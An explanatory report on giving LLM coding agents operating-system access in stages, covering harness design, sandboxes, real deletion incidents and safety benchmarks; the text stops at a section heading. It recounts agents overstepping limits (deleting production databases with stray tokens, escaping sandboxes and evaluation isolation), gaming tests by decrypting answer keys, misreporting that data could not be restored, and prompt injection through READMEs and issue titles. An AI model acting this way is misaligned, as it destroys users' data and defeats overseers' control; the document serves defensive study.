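# Giving language-model agents access to an operating system in stages: sandboxes, allow-lists, limits and human approval

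## What happens when a language model runs commands on a real computer?

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model requests an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to produce its next request. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) adopt a shorter definition from the programmer Simon Willison, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". These tools can include a web search or a calendar. For coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, the main tool is a computer's command line, and a command can read or delete a file, start another program or send data to another computer.

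A bad command from a language-model agent can do considerable damage on a real computer but none on a simulated one. A research team can use either, or take the agent through workable arrangements in between, one at a time, widening its access as evidence about its behaviour builds up. The arrangements differ mainly in what can stop a command after the model writes it and before it changes the machine's disk.

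Suppose a researcher has a small, everyday job for an agent. An automated test has failed in a repository (a directory of code and its change history) on the researcher's laptop. The researcher opens a terminal, starts an agent in that directory and types a request to fix the test.

### From a line of text to a running program

The software around the model is called the harness. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists tools, sandboxes, permission boundaries and execution loops among the parts of a harness. The harness first assembles a prompt. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), the prompt in Codex contains general instructions, a list of tools, a note on the file and network permissions in force, the current directory and finally the user's request. The definition of one tool, "shell", specifies that a call may contain a command, the directory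 to run it in and a time limit.

The model's reply is text, which may include a tool call, a structured fragment containing a tool's name and arguments. For the bug fix, the first call might be a request to run the test suite. Nothing has happened on the laptop yet. The model "only proposes a tool call" and cannot execute it, as *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains in describing OpenAI's hosted version of the same loop.

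The harness parses the fragment. It may check the command against a set of rules, or show it to the researcher and wait for approval. It then starts a process (a running program), usually a shell, which reads command lines and starts other programs to carry them out. Here the shell starts the test runner. Each time the test runner opens a file, it sends a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs must go through the kernel to reach the disk, the network or one another. The kernel checks whether the process has permission and grants or refuses the request.

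When the test runner finishes, the harness appends the test output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The next reply might be a request to read the file named in the error message. The cycle ends when the model replies with an ordinary message and no tool call. Bolin mentions that a single turn could involve hundreds of tool calls. Without limits, a loop can also run forever, which is why production harnesses set maximum step counts, cost ceilings and time-outs, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026).

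The model receives only the output that the harness returns, so a command that overwrites a file and prints nothing looks much like a command that had no effect. The harness may also shorten the output. OpenAI's hosted version caps the output of each command, keeping the beginning and the end and marking the gap. The returned text enters the same prompt as the researcher's instructions, although somebody else may have written it. This allows prompt injection, in which a stranger's words steer an agent into misusing its access. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) lists README files, issue reports, web pages and tool results as places where such text can appear.

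### Whose permissions the command has

An operating system tells people apart by their user accounts. Each account has a number, the user ID, which the kernel attaches to the processes the account's owner starts. Every file has permissions that specify which accounts may read it, change it or run it as a program. When a process tries to open a file, the kernel compares the process's IDs with the file's permissions, without taking the purpose of the request into account.

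When one process starts another, the new one is called its child. On Linux a child inherits copies of its parent's user and group IDs, according to the manual page *credentials(7)*. A few special programs can switch to another identity, such as sudo, which runs a command with an administrator's rights, but an ordinary program keeps the IDs it inherited. On the researcher's laptop, the terminal starts the shell, the shell starts the harness, and the harness starts the test runner. All of these, and whatever the tests start, run under the same user ID. The kernel's permission check therefore treats a deletion that the model requested the same as one that the researcher typed.

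GitHub warns users of Copilot CLI, its command-line agent, that with automatic approval switched on, the agent has the same access to files as they do and can run any shell command they can. Asking for approval first does not reduce that access. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools work outside the folder where it started, but an approved shell command can still write anywhere the user's account can, according to Anthropic's security documentation.

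Nagashima (2026) observes in *Coding Agents in KVM* that running an agent in an ordinary user account exposes all the files and sessions the account can reach. On a typical laptop, these include other projects, private documents, logged-in browser sessions and credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that prove a person's identity to other systems). File permissions protect these from other accounts, but not from the owner's own processes. For example, Claude Code on Linux keeps its own tokens in a file that only the owner may read. Unless something else blocks them, the agent's commands can read that file too, because they run as the owner.

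The simplest remedy is a separate account for the agent. Nagashima says this takes minimal setup, but notes that the agent still shares the host's kernel and can still open any file that every account can open. Many people take no precautions. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that 38.2% were using a sandbox, an execution environment that limits which files, processes and network destinations a program can reach. Another 51.5% had never used one. The survey was informal, and Prasakis recruited through professional contacts and university forums. A third of the sample worked in security, so sandbox use among all coding-agent users may well be lower.

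Pirch and colleagues compare this arrangement to an operating system, with the model as the untrusted user, the tools as the requests that programs make to a kernel, and the harness as the kernel. The comparison is useful for showing both what a harness should be and where harnesses fall short. A real kernel runs at a privilege level that ordinary programs cannot touch. But Pirch and colleagues tested four open-source assistants of the OpenClaw type, which are more loosely built than commercial coding agents, and in all four the code that controlled file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that handled incoming text.

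The protection a check provides therefore depends on where it is enforced. The University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code distinguishes permission rules, which the harness evaluates before a tool runs, from sandbox limits, which the kernel enforces on a command and all its child processes, whatever the command does. The harness can evaluate only the request. Once the process is running, the kernel can still deny it access to a file, but without a sandbox, a process running under an ordinary account has the same access as the user.

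### Containers and virtual machines

Containers and virtual machines are two common ways to give an agent access to less than the whole laptop, and people often confuse them. A container is an isolated set of processes with its own view of files and network. It starts from an image, a package that holds the application's programs and libraries, and the host's kernel supplies the remaining operating-system functions (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017, *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security*). This keeps containers small, and Docker's *Use containers to Build, Share and Run your applications* gives tens of megabytes as a typical image size.

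A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a layer of software called a hypervisor separates it from the host. In Nagashima's system, the agent has full administrator rights inside the virtual machine, so it can install compilers and repair packages. Only the user administers the host.

Containers on one machine share one kernel, so a kernel bug that one container can exploit affects all of them, as Ghosh notes, and a process that exploits it may gain control of the host. A process that takes over a virtual machine's kernel controls only that virtual machine, and still has to get through the hypervisor to reach the host. Virtual machines use more memory, take longer to start and add a second operating system to maintain, though stripped-down versions start faster. Ghosh gives boot times in the low hundreds of milliseconds for Firecracker, the kind that Amazon's cloud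 uses.

Neither a virtual machine nor a separate physical machine protects what the user places inside it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes a desktop product, Cowork, whose first version ran in a virtual machine that could access only a workspace folder and a settings folder on the host. A misbehaving agent could still wreck the workspace. Nagashima makes the same point about a separate physical machine, which does not restrict network traffic or protect credentials copied onto it.

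### What the bug fix needs from the host

Fixing the test takes five kinds of step. The last is pushing a branch, which means sending a named line of changes to the shared copy of the repository on a server, where colleagues can review it.

| Step | What the host must supply | What the same access also permits under an ordinary account |
|---|---|---|
| Read the test and the code | Read access to the repository | Reading any other file the researcher can open |
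| Install a missing package | A network route to a package registry, a place to write the package, and often permission to run its installation code | Sending data to any reachable address; running code that strangers wrote |
| Edit the code | Write access to the repository | Overwriting or deleting any file the researcher can change |
| Run the tests | The right to start processes; processor time, memory and disk space | Running any program the researcher can run, for as long as it likes |
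| Push the branch | A network route to the server and a credential with write access | Changing any repository the credential covers |

Only the installation and the push need a network, and only the push needs a credential for the repository. Reading, editing and testing can happen on a machine with no network connection, provided the harness has some other way to reach the model. GitHub documents a Copilot CLI configuration with a similar limit, in which the agent may explore the code, edit it and commit changes locally, but may not push.

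An agent that may edit code and run the tests in effect has permission to run any program, because the tests execute whatever the agent has just written. The final push also carries risks. Ghosh, considering almost the same job, observes that the three things it requires (a network, credentials and a way to hand back the work) are also the three ways it can do harm. Handing back work can mean changing the files that determine which programs the server runs automatically on the next push. A colleague who looks at the result may also have no sign that an agent was involved, because when Copilot CLI opens a pull request (a change proposed for review), GitHub lists the user as its author.

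### How likely, and how bad

Anthropic divides the risk of an agent into how likely it is to fail and how much damage a failure could do. The blast radius is the most an agent could destroy, leak or alter with its access, however unlikely that is. In Anthropic's experience, better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, but the blast radius has grown as agents have become more capable and gained more access.

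Even a small risk per command adds up, because agents run so many commands. Suppose, for illustration, that one command in 10,000 does serious damage, that failures are independent, and that an agent runs 300 commands a day. Over 30 days it runs 9,000 commands, and the chance of at least one damaging command is 1 − 0.9999^9000, or about 59%. Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed. Anthropic reports that, on a prompt injection benchmark, attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and around 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses.

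An agent's error rate doesn't determine how much damage a single command can do. If the agent runs under the researcher's ordinary account, its worst command can delete every project on the laptop and leak every key. If the same agent runs in a virtual machine that holds one copy of the repository and no credentials, it makes errors just as often, but its worst command can destroy only an afternoon's work. The argument for starting with access is that a team can inspect and change what an agent can reach, but can only estimate how the model will behave.

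However, the two quantities are not completely independent, because a more capable model can do more with the same access, including finding a way around its limits. Anthropic judged the blast radius of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, too large for release in April 2026.

### Five stages

A programme that wants to raise an agent's access gradually could use a sequence like this one:

1. The agent works on a simulated computer.
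2. The agent runs commands on a disposable real machine without a network.
3. The agent reads from the host through a restricted action layer, a component that accepts only a defined set of requests.
4. The agent writes files and runs commands in a confined workspace, and a reviewer approves exceptions.
5. The agent works unattended inside the same boundary.

The sequence is an illustration, not a standard. It condenses published tier schemes, including the graduated permission modes that Zhou and colleagues describe and the three containment patterns in Anthropic's account of its products. Claude Code's modes follow a similar progression. Manual mode starts with read-only permissions, "accept edits" mode allows file changes in the working directory, and auto mode allows actions unless a second model classifies them as unsafe. Auto mode is now the default for interactive terminal sessions,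 and restricting shell commands through the operating system is a separate setting, so a developer who starts work with the default settings skips most of the stages.

The agent can run any command at Stage 2, where the machine is disposable, but almost none at Stage 3, where the machine matters. In the bug-fix example, a Stage 2 agent can repair a copy of the code if the team has already installed the missing package. A Stage 3 agent can find the fault on the researcher's own laptop but has to leave the repair to somebody else. A Stage 4 agent can finish the job, but it needs approval to install the package and again to push. A Stage 5 agent has nobody to ask, so the team must have decided in advance whether the package registry and the shared repository are inside the boundary.

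## What can go wrong when an agent has its user's full access?

A developer who skips the stages gives the agent access to everything the developer's own account can reach. Anthropic sorts the possible harms by cause. A user may direct the agent to do something harmful, through malice or carelessness. The model may take a harmful action that nobody requested. An outsider may attack through the files, tools and network connections the agent uses. Real incidents rarely fit a single category, but in most published ones the damage depended on access the job did not need.

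### Careless instructions

On the evening of 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which he published as alexeyondata, gives a timeline of what followed. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from a written description and keeps a list of everything it manages in a state file. Grigorev had just changed computers and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began building it again.

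Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the run and told the agent to remove the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder over from the old computer so that the agent could compare the two. When the agent unpacked the folder, it overwrote the new state file with the old one, which listed the live infrastructure of an online course platform. The agent then said it would use Terraform's "destroy" command, since Terraform had created the duplicates. That seemed logical to Grigorev, who let it run. By about 11 p.m. the command had deleted the course platform's network, servers and database, including two and a half years of students' work. The automatic snapshots (saved copies of the database) were gone too.

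Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, and Grigorev accepts the blame. The mistake could affect the course platform only because both projects shared one Terraform setup and the agent's commands ran with credentials that could delete the entire platform. Grigorev had combined the projects to save perhaps $5–10 a month, against the agent's advice to keep them separate.

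A user can also be careless just by pasting in a single prompt. In an internal exercise, an Anthropic employee launched Claude Code with a prompt from a phishing email.

### Actions nobody asked for

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026 an agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. According to the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent encountered a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task and sent a deletion request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. In nine seconds, this deleted the volume, which held the production database that customers were using.

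Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and had no idea that it could delete anything. He says Railway offered no narrower kind. Abdelwahab disputes this in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious, and that this one had the widest access available. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the agent used the programming interface, which carried them out immediately.

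Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager and pursue the user's goal in ways the user would not approve. It may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, or follow injected instructions. It may also be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing this in practice at the time. The PocketOS agent seems to have been overeager in using a token it happened to find, and mistaken in treating the volume as part of staging. Anthropic's internal incident log includes similar cases. One agent met a login error and searched configuration files for other tokens. Another, asked to cancel a job, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

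Crane and Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, both quote a written confession from the agent. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the database, because the model wrote it afterwards in reply to a question and could have written something equally plausible whatever the cause.

An agent from the company Replit also confessed, in July 2025, but its account of the damage was wrong. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's platform. This happened during a code freeze, when nothing in the live system was supposed to change. The freeze was only an instruction, so the agent's commands could still reach the production database. The agent then told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version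 would not work, but he recovered the data by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company was introducing automatic separation of development and production databases, which removes the agent's access to production data instead of repeating the instruction.

The same month, Google's Gemini CLI destroyed a product manager's files using only the access its task required. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* records that the user, Anuraag Gupta, had asked it to move the contents of one folder into a new one, but the command to create the new folder failed and the agent carried on as if it existed. A move command aimed at a missing folder can treat the folder's name as a new file name, so that each file replaces the one before. The moves overwrote all but one file, and attempts to reverse them failed.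 Because the task was to move those files, no sensible limit on the agent's permissions would have prevented the loss, but a backup would have made it harmless.

In another deletion, an agent emptying a test folder also erased real files. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) relays a developer's account, posted on Reddit. Claude Code was rebuilding a test folder called "mirror", where changes were not supposed to affect the real files. But 614 folders in the mirror were junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else, in this case to the developer's working files. While emptying the test folder, the agent followed the links and deleted about 55,550 files in 103 seconds, of which 48,218 were real work.

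Anthropic says that better models make fewer mistakes like these, but it has also found them better at reaching a goal by unexpected paths, often by "routing around restrictions nobody thought to write down". Claude models have searched a repository's history for the answers to a coding test, identified the benchmark they were taking in order to decrypt its answer key, and left a sandbox to finish a task. Anthropic describes a trend but gives no counts to measure it.

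In the PocketOS case, Crane stresses that the company was paying for the flagship model. A weaker one might have stopped at the credential error. The safety rule that the agent quoted afterwards prohibited destructive commands in Git, the version control program, unless the user asked for them, so it did not literally cover deleting a storage volume. An engineer would have understood the rule's purpose, but a team cannot write a rule for every destructive action that a capable model might find.

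### Text that turns into commands

Prompt injection can let a stranger run commands on a computer without having an account there, knowing a password or exploiting a bug in the operating system. Suppose the package missing from the bug fix comes with a README file, and a stranger has added a command to it, worded as a setup instruction. The agent opens the file to learn how to install the package. If the model treats the added text as part of the job, its next tool call contains the stranger's command, which runs with the researcher's permissions.

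Such text can also hide in pull requests, Git histories and the instruction files that projects keep for coding agents, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. Once the model has emitted a dangerous call, the harness has to stop it, as Plaskett (2026) points out in *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, and some coding agents ship with their sandbox switched off. In the security bulletin *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), AWS acknowledged prompt injection problems in these two coding assistants involving commands that could run without human confirmation. Invisible characters could disguise some of them.

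Occasionally an attacker can bypass the model. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks on Claude Code that worked before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In the most direct case, Claude Code read a repository's settings at startup, and those settings could specify a command to run. Claude Code now reads those settings only after the user has agreed to trust the folder.

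The compromise of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, began with the title of a GitHub issue (a bug report or request). On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up an agent to sort new issues, according to *Clinejection* by Khan, the researcher who disclosed the flaw. The agent could run shell commands, and its prompt included each issue's title, as Willison (2026) explains in a post also called *Clinejection*. Anyone with a GitHub account can write an issue title, so an attacker could use one to run commands in the sorting job. From there, the attacker could tamper with cached files to reach the separate jobs that held Cline's publishing credentials.

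On 17 February 2026 somebody used a stolen token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. Rizwan's *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, traces the weakness to prompt injection in the job that sorted bug reports and to badly configured permissions. The only change was an added script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, but the script could as easily have installed something malicious. The altered version was available for about eight hours, according to The Hacker News (2026), and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Sorting bug reports does not require a shell, and without one, a hostile issue title could have done little more than cause an issue to be mislabelled.

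Attackers have also targeted an assistant's own code. In July 2025 someone used a stolen access token to add malicious code to Amazon Q's extension for a popular code editor, and Amazon shipped it in a release. AWS (2025) found that the code failed to run because of a syntax error.

Models have since become much harder to hijack. In August 2026 Willison discussed a test, commissioned by Anthropic, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running in auto mode. Later that month, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) described an attack that works about 80% of the time, as reported by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. The two findings are compatible because the 720 attempts came from 72 prepared scenarios, while Rehberger looked for a weakness that nobody had prepared for, as a real attacker would.

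### Which harms can be undone

For a team deciding how much access to give, it matters less where a harm started than whether anyone can reverse it.

Lost files can be recovered if a copy survives somewhere the deletion did not reach. Much of the recovery in these cases was luck. Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane all recovered data they had good reason to think was gone. Grigorev could see no snapshots in his account, but Amazon's support staff found one and restored it 24 hours later. Crane believed the backups had been deleted with the volume, but Railway kept disaster copies at another site. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that William Baude, a law professor, lost a year of lecture notes after asking Claude to update page numbers, and recovered them from Dropbox.

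The developer with the mirror folder had a Git repository but no remote copy. The deletion damaged the part of the repository that stores file contents, leaving thousands of file names without their contents. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without a safety check, partly because people can review such edits through version control. That is reasonable for edits, as long as the history also exists somewhere the agent cannot delete it.

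Users can lose time even when they recover their data. PocketOS was down for more than 30 hours over a weekend, and rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent a day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

The owner of a leaked key cannot make it secret again. They can only revoke it and issue a new one, which requires knowing about the leak. Anthropic warns that when injected text leads an agent to send data out, the log records only a successful, authorised request. A stolen key may also keep working after the flaw that exposed it is fixed. Khan dates the end of Cline's vulnerability to 9 February, and the attacker used the stolen token to publish eight days later.

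Changes to start-up and configuration files are easy to reverse but also easy to miss. A shell runs certain files whenever it opens, so a line added to one of them runs again each time, even long after the agent has finished. NVIDIA is equally concerned about the agent's own configuration, where an attacker can add commands that run on particular events, often outside the sandbox. If that configuration is part of a repository, the added commands can affect everyone who clones the repository. An injected instruction can also persist in the files where an agent keeps notes between sessions, because the agent loads them at every start.

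Whether an action on an outside system can be undone depends on whoever runs that system. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to requests from programs, so the same request would now be only a nuisance. Cline withdrew its altered release within hours, but that did not uninstall OpenClaw from the machines that already had it.

The bug fix could produce all four kinds of harm:

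| Harm | How the bug fix could cause it | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost files | A test's clean-up step follows a link out of the repository, or the agent discards edits that the researcher has not committed | A copy that the agent's commands cannot reach; the Git history will not usually contain uncommitted edits |
| Leaked secrets | The new package's installation code reads a key and sends it to a stranger | Nothing recalls the key; the researcher can revoke it after discovering the leak |
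| Changed start-up or configuration files | An injected instruction adds a command that runs whenever the researcher opens a terminal | Removing the command, if somebody finds it, and then repairing whatever it did in the meantime |
| Actions on outside systems | The pushed branch contains a password, or sets off automatic jobs on the server | Deleting the branch removes the change, but not copies that others have made or the effects of the jobs |

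If the agent only reads and edits the code, a backup can undo most of the harm it might do. The harms the researcher cannot reverse come mostly from installing the package, pushing the branch, or running tests with network access. Without a network, the agent could still wreck the repository or alter a start-up file, but restoring the disk from an earlier copy would repair both.

### What an agent adds to running untrusted code

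Developers already run strangers' code regularly. Anthropic observes that its typical Claude Code user installs packages from untrusted sources several times a week. A package's installation script has the same access to the laptop as an agent, and the people who received OpenClaw from Cline got it through an ordinary installation. A developer who accepts that risk might reasonably ask why an agent, which is at least meant to help, deserves more suspicion.

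The objection is correct about access, and a badly written script can empty a disk as fast as an agent can. But an agent lets more people get a command run. An attacker who uses a package has to publish one or take one over, and then get the developer to install it. With an agent, it may be enough to write a sentence where the agent will read it, such as in a README or a bug report, which used to be harmless for a developer to read.

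Packages are also easier to check than an agent's commands. A package is a fixed piece of code that many people run, so a developer can insist on a known version, verify its signature or wait for someone else to find problems. An agent writes its commands as it works, for one machine, and no one has run them before. Anthropic notes that the usual checks on dependencies deal with malicious code but miss injected instructions. Even without an attacker, the agent works from an interpretation of the task, which Abdelwahab says can drift.

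The PocketOS deletion shows most clearly that an agent can do what malware does without an attacker. While trying to finish a routine job, the agent searched a laptop for tokens and used one to delete a database. A security company that found a package doing this would call it malware.

An ordinary user account is still a poor place to install packages written by strangers. Agents read files, open network connections and start processes like any other program, so existing isolation tools for untrusted code work on them too. A boundary around the agent also restricts every package it installs.

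## What can be learned while the computer is simulated or disposable?

Stages 1 and 2 let a team watch an agent make mistakes before its commands can reach a machine that matters. The team can have a second language model invent each command's output, use mock commands that return prewritten answers, or run the commands on a real operating system in a container or virtual machine that is deleted afterwards. The first option takes the least preparation. The third comes closest to the researcher's laptop, but it still leaves out much of what made the incidents of 2025 and 2026 damaging.

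### A language model in place of the computer

The first method goes back to ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues published in 2023. When the agent requests an action, GPT-4 writes a plausible output instead of the tool actually running, and the agent continues as if that output were real. Another language model then judges whether the agent behaved dangerously. ToolEmu had 144 test cases in nine risk categories and 36 toolkits containing 311 tools, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, a review of 40 benchmarks by Li, Fung and colleagues (2026). Even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. That score is out of date because the agents ran on 2023 models, but the method is still in use.

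The main advantage of emulation is speed. Li and colleagues report that an emulated test takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in a real sandbox. A team also doesn't have to install or own the tools, so it can see how an agent would handle a bank account or a production database without having either.

The drawback is that the emulator can produce unrealistic results. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu identified to be realistic, so almost a third were false alarms. They reviewed only failures that ToolEmu had flagged, so this percentage doesn't measure how many real failures the emulator missed.

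Newer models still make poor emulators, at least when a command changes something. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the exact state of a small software system, a tool call and the tool's code, and asked for the output and the resulting state. When nothing should have changed, the models got the state right 97–100% of the time. When several values had to change together, their accuracy fell sharply. In cases with three to six changes, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced the right output 76.5% of the time but the right state only 8.5% of the time. An agent in such a simulation would receive convincing replies that no longer matched the state of the system.

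The scoring was strict, since a state had to match exactly and some values, such as clock times, were not always available to the model. But Liu and colleagues also made the task easier by providing the current state, which an emulator normally has to work out from the conversation so far. They also trained a small specialised model that beat all seven on this measure, so emulators may improve. Developers already rely heavily on emulators for training. *CM2* (2026) calls simulation by language models the dominant approach to teaching agents to use tools, because real services are expensive to maintain.

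For safety testing, an emulator is most useful for finding out which actions an agent will request. For example, a plausible error message is enough to test whether the agent reports a failed login or starts searching for another token. The emulator can't reliably show what that token would have unlocked, because that depends on the real system.

### Mock commands with fixed answers

A mock command has the name and arguments of a real one but returns a prepared response. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), which tests how agents handle risky third-party skills (add-ons that extend what an agent can do), uses mocks that give the same response every time and record how the agent called them. Nothing reaches the network, but researchers can check the record for unsafe attempts. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), the agent has 53 general-purpose tools, including web search and a terminal, and the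 software matches each request to a stored response.

Fixed answers make comparisons easier. If the agent starts making unsafe requests after a team changes the model, the team knows that the simulated computer did not change too. The runs also use few resources, but preparing them takes work. *OpenSkillRisk* tried each task with a standard agent, inspected the records and revised the instructions, files and mocks until the task ran properly. Human experts then reviewed it.

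Whoever writes a mock also has to anticipate the agent's commands, because the mock will have no good response to any they missed. It can record that the agent tried to run an installation script, but not show what the script would have done. Mocks are therefore best for a few well-defined actions that nobody wants to happen even in a test, such as sending an email or paying an invoice.

### Real commands on a disposable machine

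In the third setting the commands really run, and the team can inspect any damage. This takes more work, because every task needs files, programs and often a copy of some online service. It is also still unusual: Li and colleagues classed only four of their 40 benchmarks as running real tools in containers, and one as using live systems.

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025), a well-known early example, tested seven models on 356 tasks with a real command line, file system and web browser, plus local copies of services such as GitLab. After each run, a script checked the machine for damage, and a language model checked the record for unsafe attempts. By the language model's ratings, agents using Claude Sonnet 4 behaved unsafely in 49% of the tasks where they encountered the risk, and agents using o3-mini did so in 73%. These models are now old, so their scores are mainly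 of historical interest.

The runs are still hard to judge. For o3-mini, the scripts found damage in only 32% of tasks, less than half the rate the language model reported, partly because scripts miss attempts that fail. But the language model also missed many unsafe runs. Two people who reviewed a sample of 100 runs by GPT-4o judged 72% unsafe, while the language model had flagged 36%. It often overlooked cases where the agent carried out an unsafe request without agreeing to it in words.

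According to *ShellBench* (2026), OS-Harm took a similar approach to desktop software, with 150 tasks covering misuse, prompt injection and harmful mistakes. *ShellBench* builds safety checks into everyday tasks, for example by testing whether an agent answering email withholds private information.

The most recent results for coding agents are from *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, October 2026). *V3AST-Bench* tested 11 models in five harnesses on 212 tasks, starting a fresh container for every run. Some tasks contained a dangerous request from the user, while others hid the danger in files, search results or command output. Scripts, rather than a language model, judged the outcome by checking, for example, whether a fake secret had arrived at a receiving server or whether protected files were gone.

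Each task also had a harmless twin, with the same work to do but no trap. A task counted towards an agent's safety score only if the agent completed the twin in all four attempts, so an agent couldn't look safe by being incompetent. The score was then

harm rate = (counted tasks with harm in at least one of four runs) ÷ (all counted tasks).

Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code had a harm rate of 20.9%, compared with 52.8% for Opus 4.6 in the same harness. GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex had a rate of 63.6%. Qwen3.8-Max in a harness called Pi had the lowest rate, 18.7%. Anthropic has since released newer models.

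These rates give the share of tasks in which at least one of four runs went wrong. For Opus 4.8, the chance of harm in a single run, averaged over the counted tasks, is between 5.2%, if every affected task went wrong in only one run, and 20.9%, if every affected task went wrong in all four. The tasks were also full of traps, and Feng and colleagues switched off the permission checks in Claude Code and the approvals and sandbox in Codex. The results show what an agent does when only its own judgement restrains it, but they don't predict how often it will cause harm in ordinary use. A team should know how its agent behaves without safeguards before adding any that might hide that behaviour.

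The harness greatly affected the harm rate of some models. GLM-5.3 had a harm rate of 28.4% in a minimal harness and 77.0% in Codex, though it completed 96.2% of the harmless twins in both. A team therefore can't rely on a harm rate measured in one harness if it deploys the model in another.

Tests can expose harmful behaviour through ordinary requests, without traps set by an attacker. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 500 such requests to measure how often agents went beyond what the user had asked. In one, the user wanted a small folder tidied up. It contained obvious rubbish and an old settings file with the only copy of a set of production credentials. Three of the four agent products deleted the credentials. Over the full set, the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask.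 OpenHands also completed slightly more of the tasks, so its lower rate did not come from doing less work.

Qu and colleagues recorded the shell commands and the harness's internal file operations, compared the files before and after each run, and applied fixed rules to the results. In a sample of 50 runs, the rules flagged every case that a human reviewer considered overstepping, but about a quarter of the cases they flagged were false alarms, all from a single type of scenario.

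Deleting the machine does not undo what an agent did outside it. According to Feng and colleagues, in July 2026 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got past their isolation and ran unauthorised code on the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub the same month, during an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. This is why Stage 2 has no network. How strong the machine's isolation needs to be is a separate question about isolation technology.

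### The bug fix in an emulator and in a container

Suppose a team wants to know whether its agent can safely fix the failing test, so it prepares two hazards. The missing package has an installation script that sends a key file to a stranger, and one of the tests has a clean-up step that follows a link out of the repository and deletes whatever it finds there.

In the emulator, the team describes the repository and the task but not the hazards, because nobody would know about them on a real laptop. In the container, it installs the actual repository, a fake key, a folder of decoy files behind the link, a local package registry, and a local server to receive anything the script sends. It also sets up a local copy of the shared repository to receive the push.

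| Step | In the emulator | In the container |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | The model writes a plausible error message, possibly naming a file that does not exist | The test runner reports the actual error, and the clean-up step deletes the decoy files |
| Install the package | The model replies that installation succeeded | Installation succeeds, and the script sends the fake key to the local server |
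| Edit the code | The model confirms the edit and has to remember it | The file on disk changes |
| Run the tests again | The model decides whether the fix worked | The tests pass or fail |
| Push the branch | The model can report a refused login, to see what the agent does next | The local repository accepts or refuses the branch, and the team can inspect it |

The agent might send the same five commands in both tests, but the emulator would show no harm while the container would show a leaked key and a deleted folder. A judge who read only the transcript would miss both. Feng and colleagues use almost the same example to argue for checking consequences directly. In their example, a malicious package can steal credentials while the visible record contains only an installation command and a success message.

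The team could tell the emulator about the installation script, and it might then simulate a leak, but this would only reproduce a hazard the team already understood. The container can also reveal hazards that nobody planned, such as a test that fills the disk.

The emulator can also produce failures that would not occur in the container. If the agent deletes a folder of temporary build files, the deletion is harmless in the container, but the emulator might falsely report that the folder held the only copy of somebody's results, and the judge would then record a serious failure.

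The emulator may be the better choice for testing the refused login. The team can try fifty different error messages in an afternoon, then build a container for the two or three that made the agent look for other credentials. Running the agent's requests in the container establishes what they do.

### Why a clean record may not carry over

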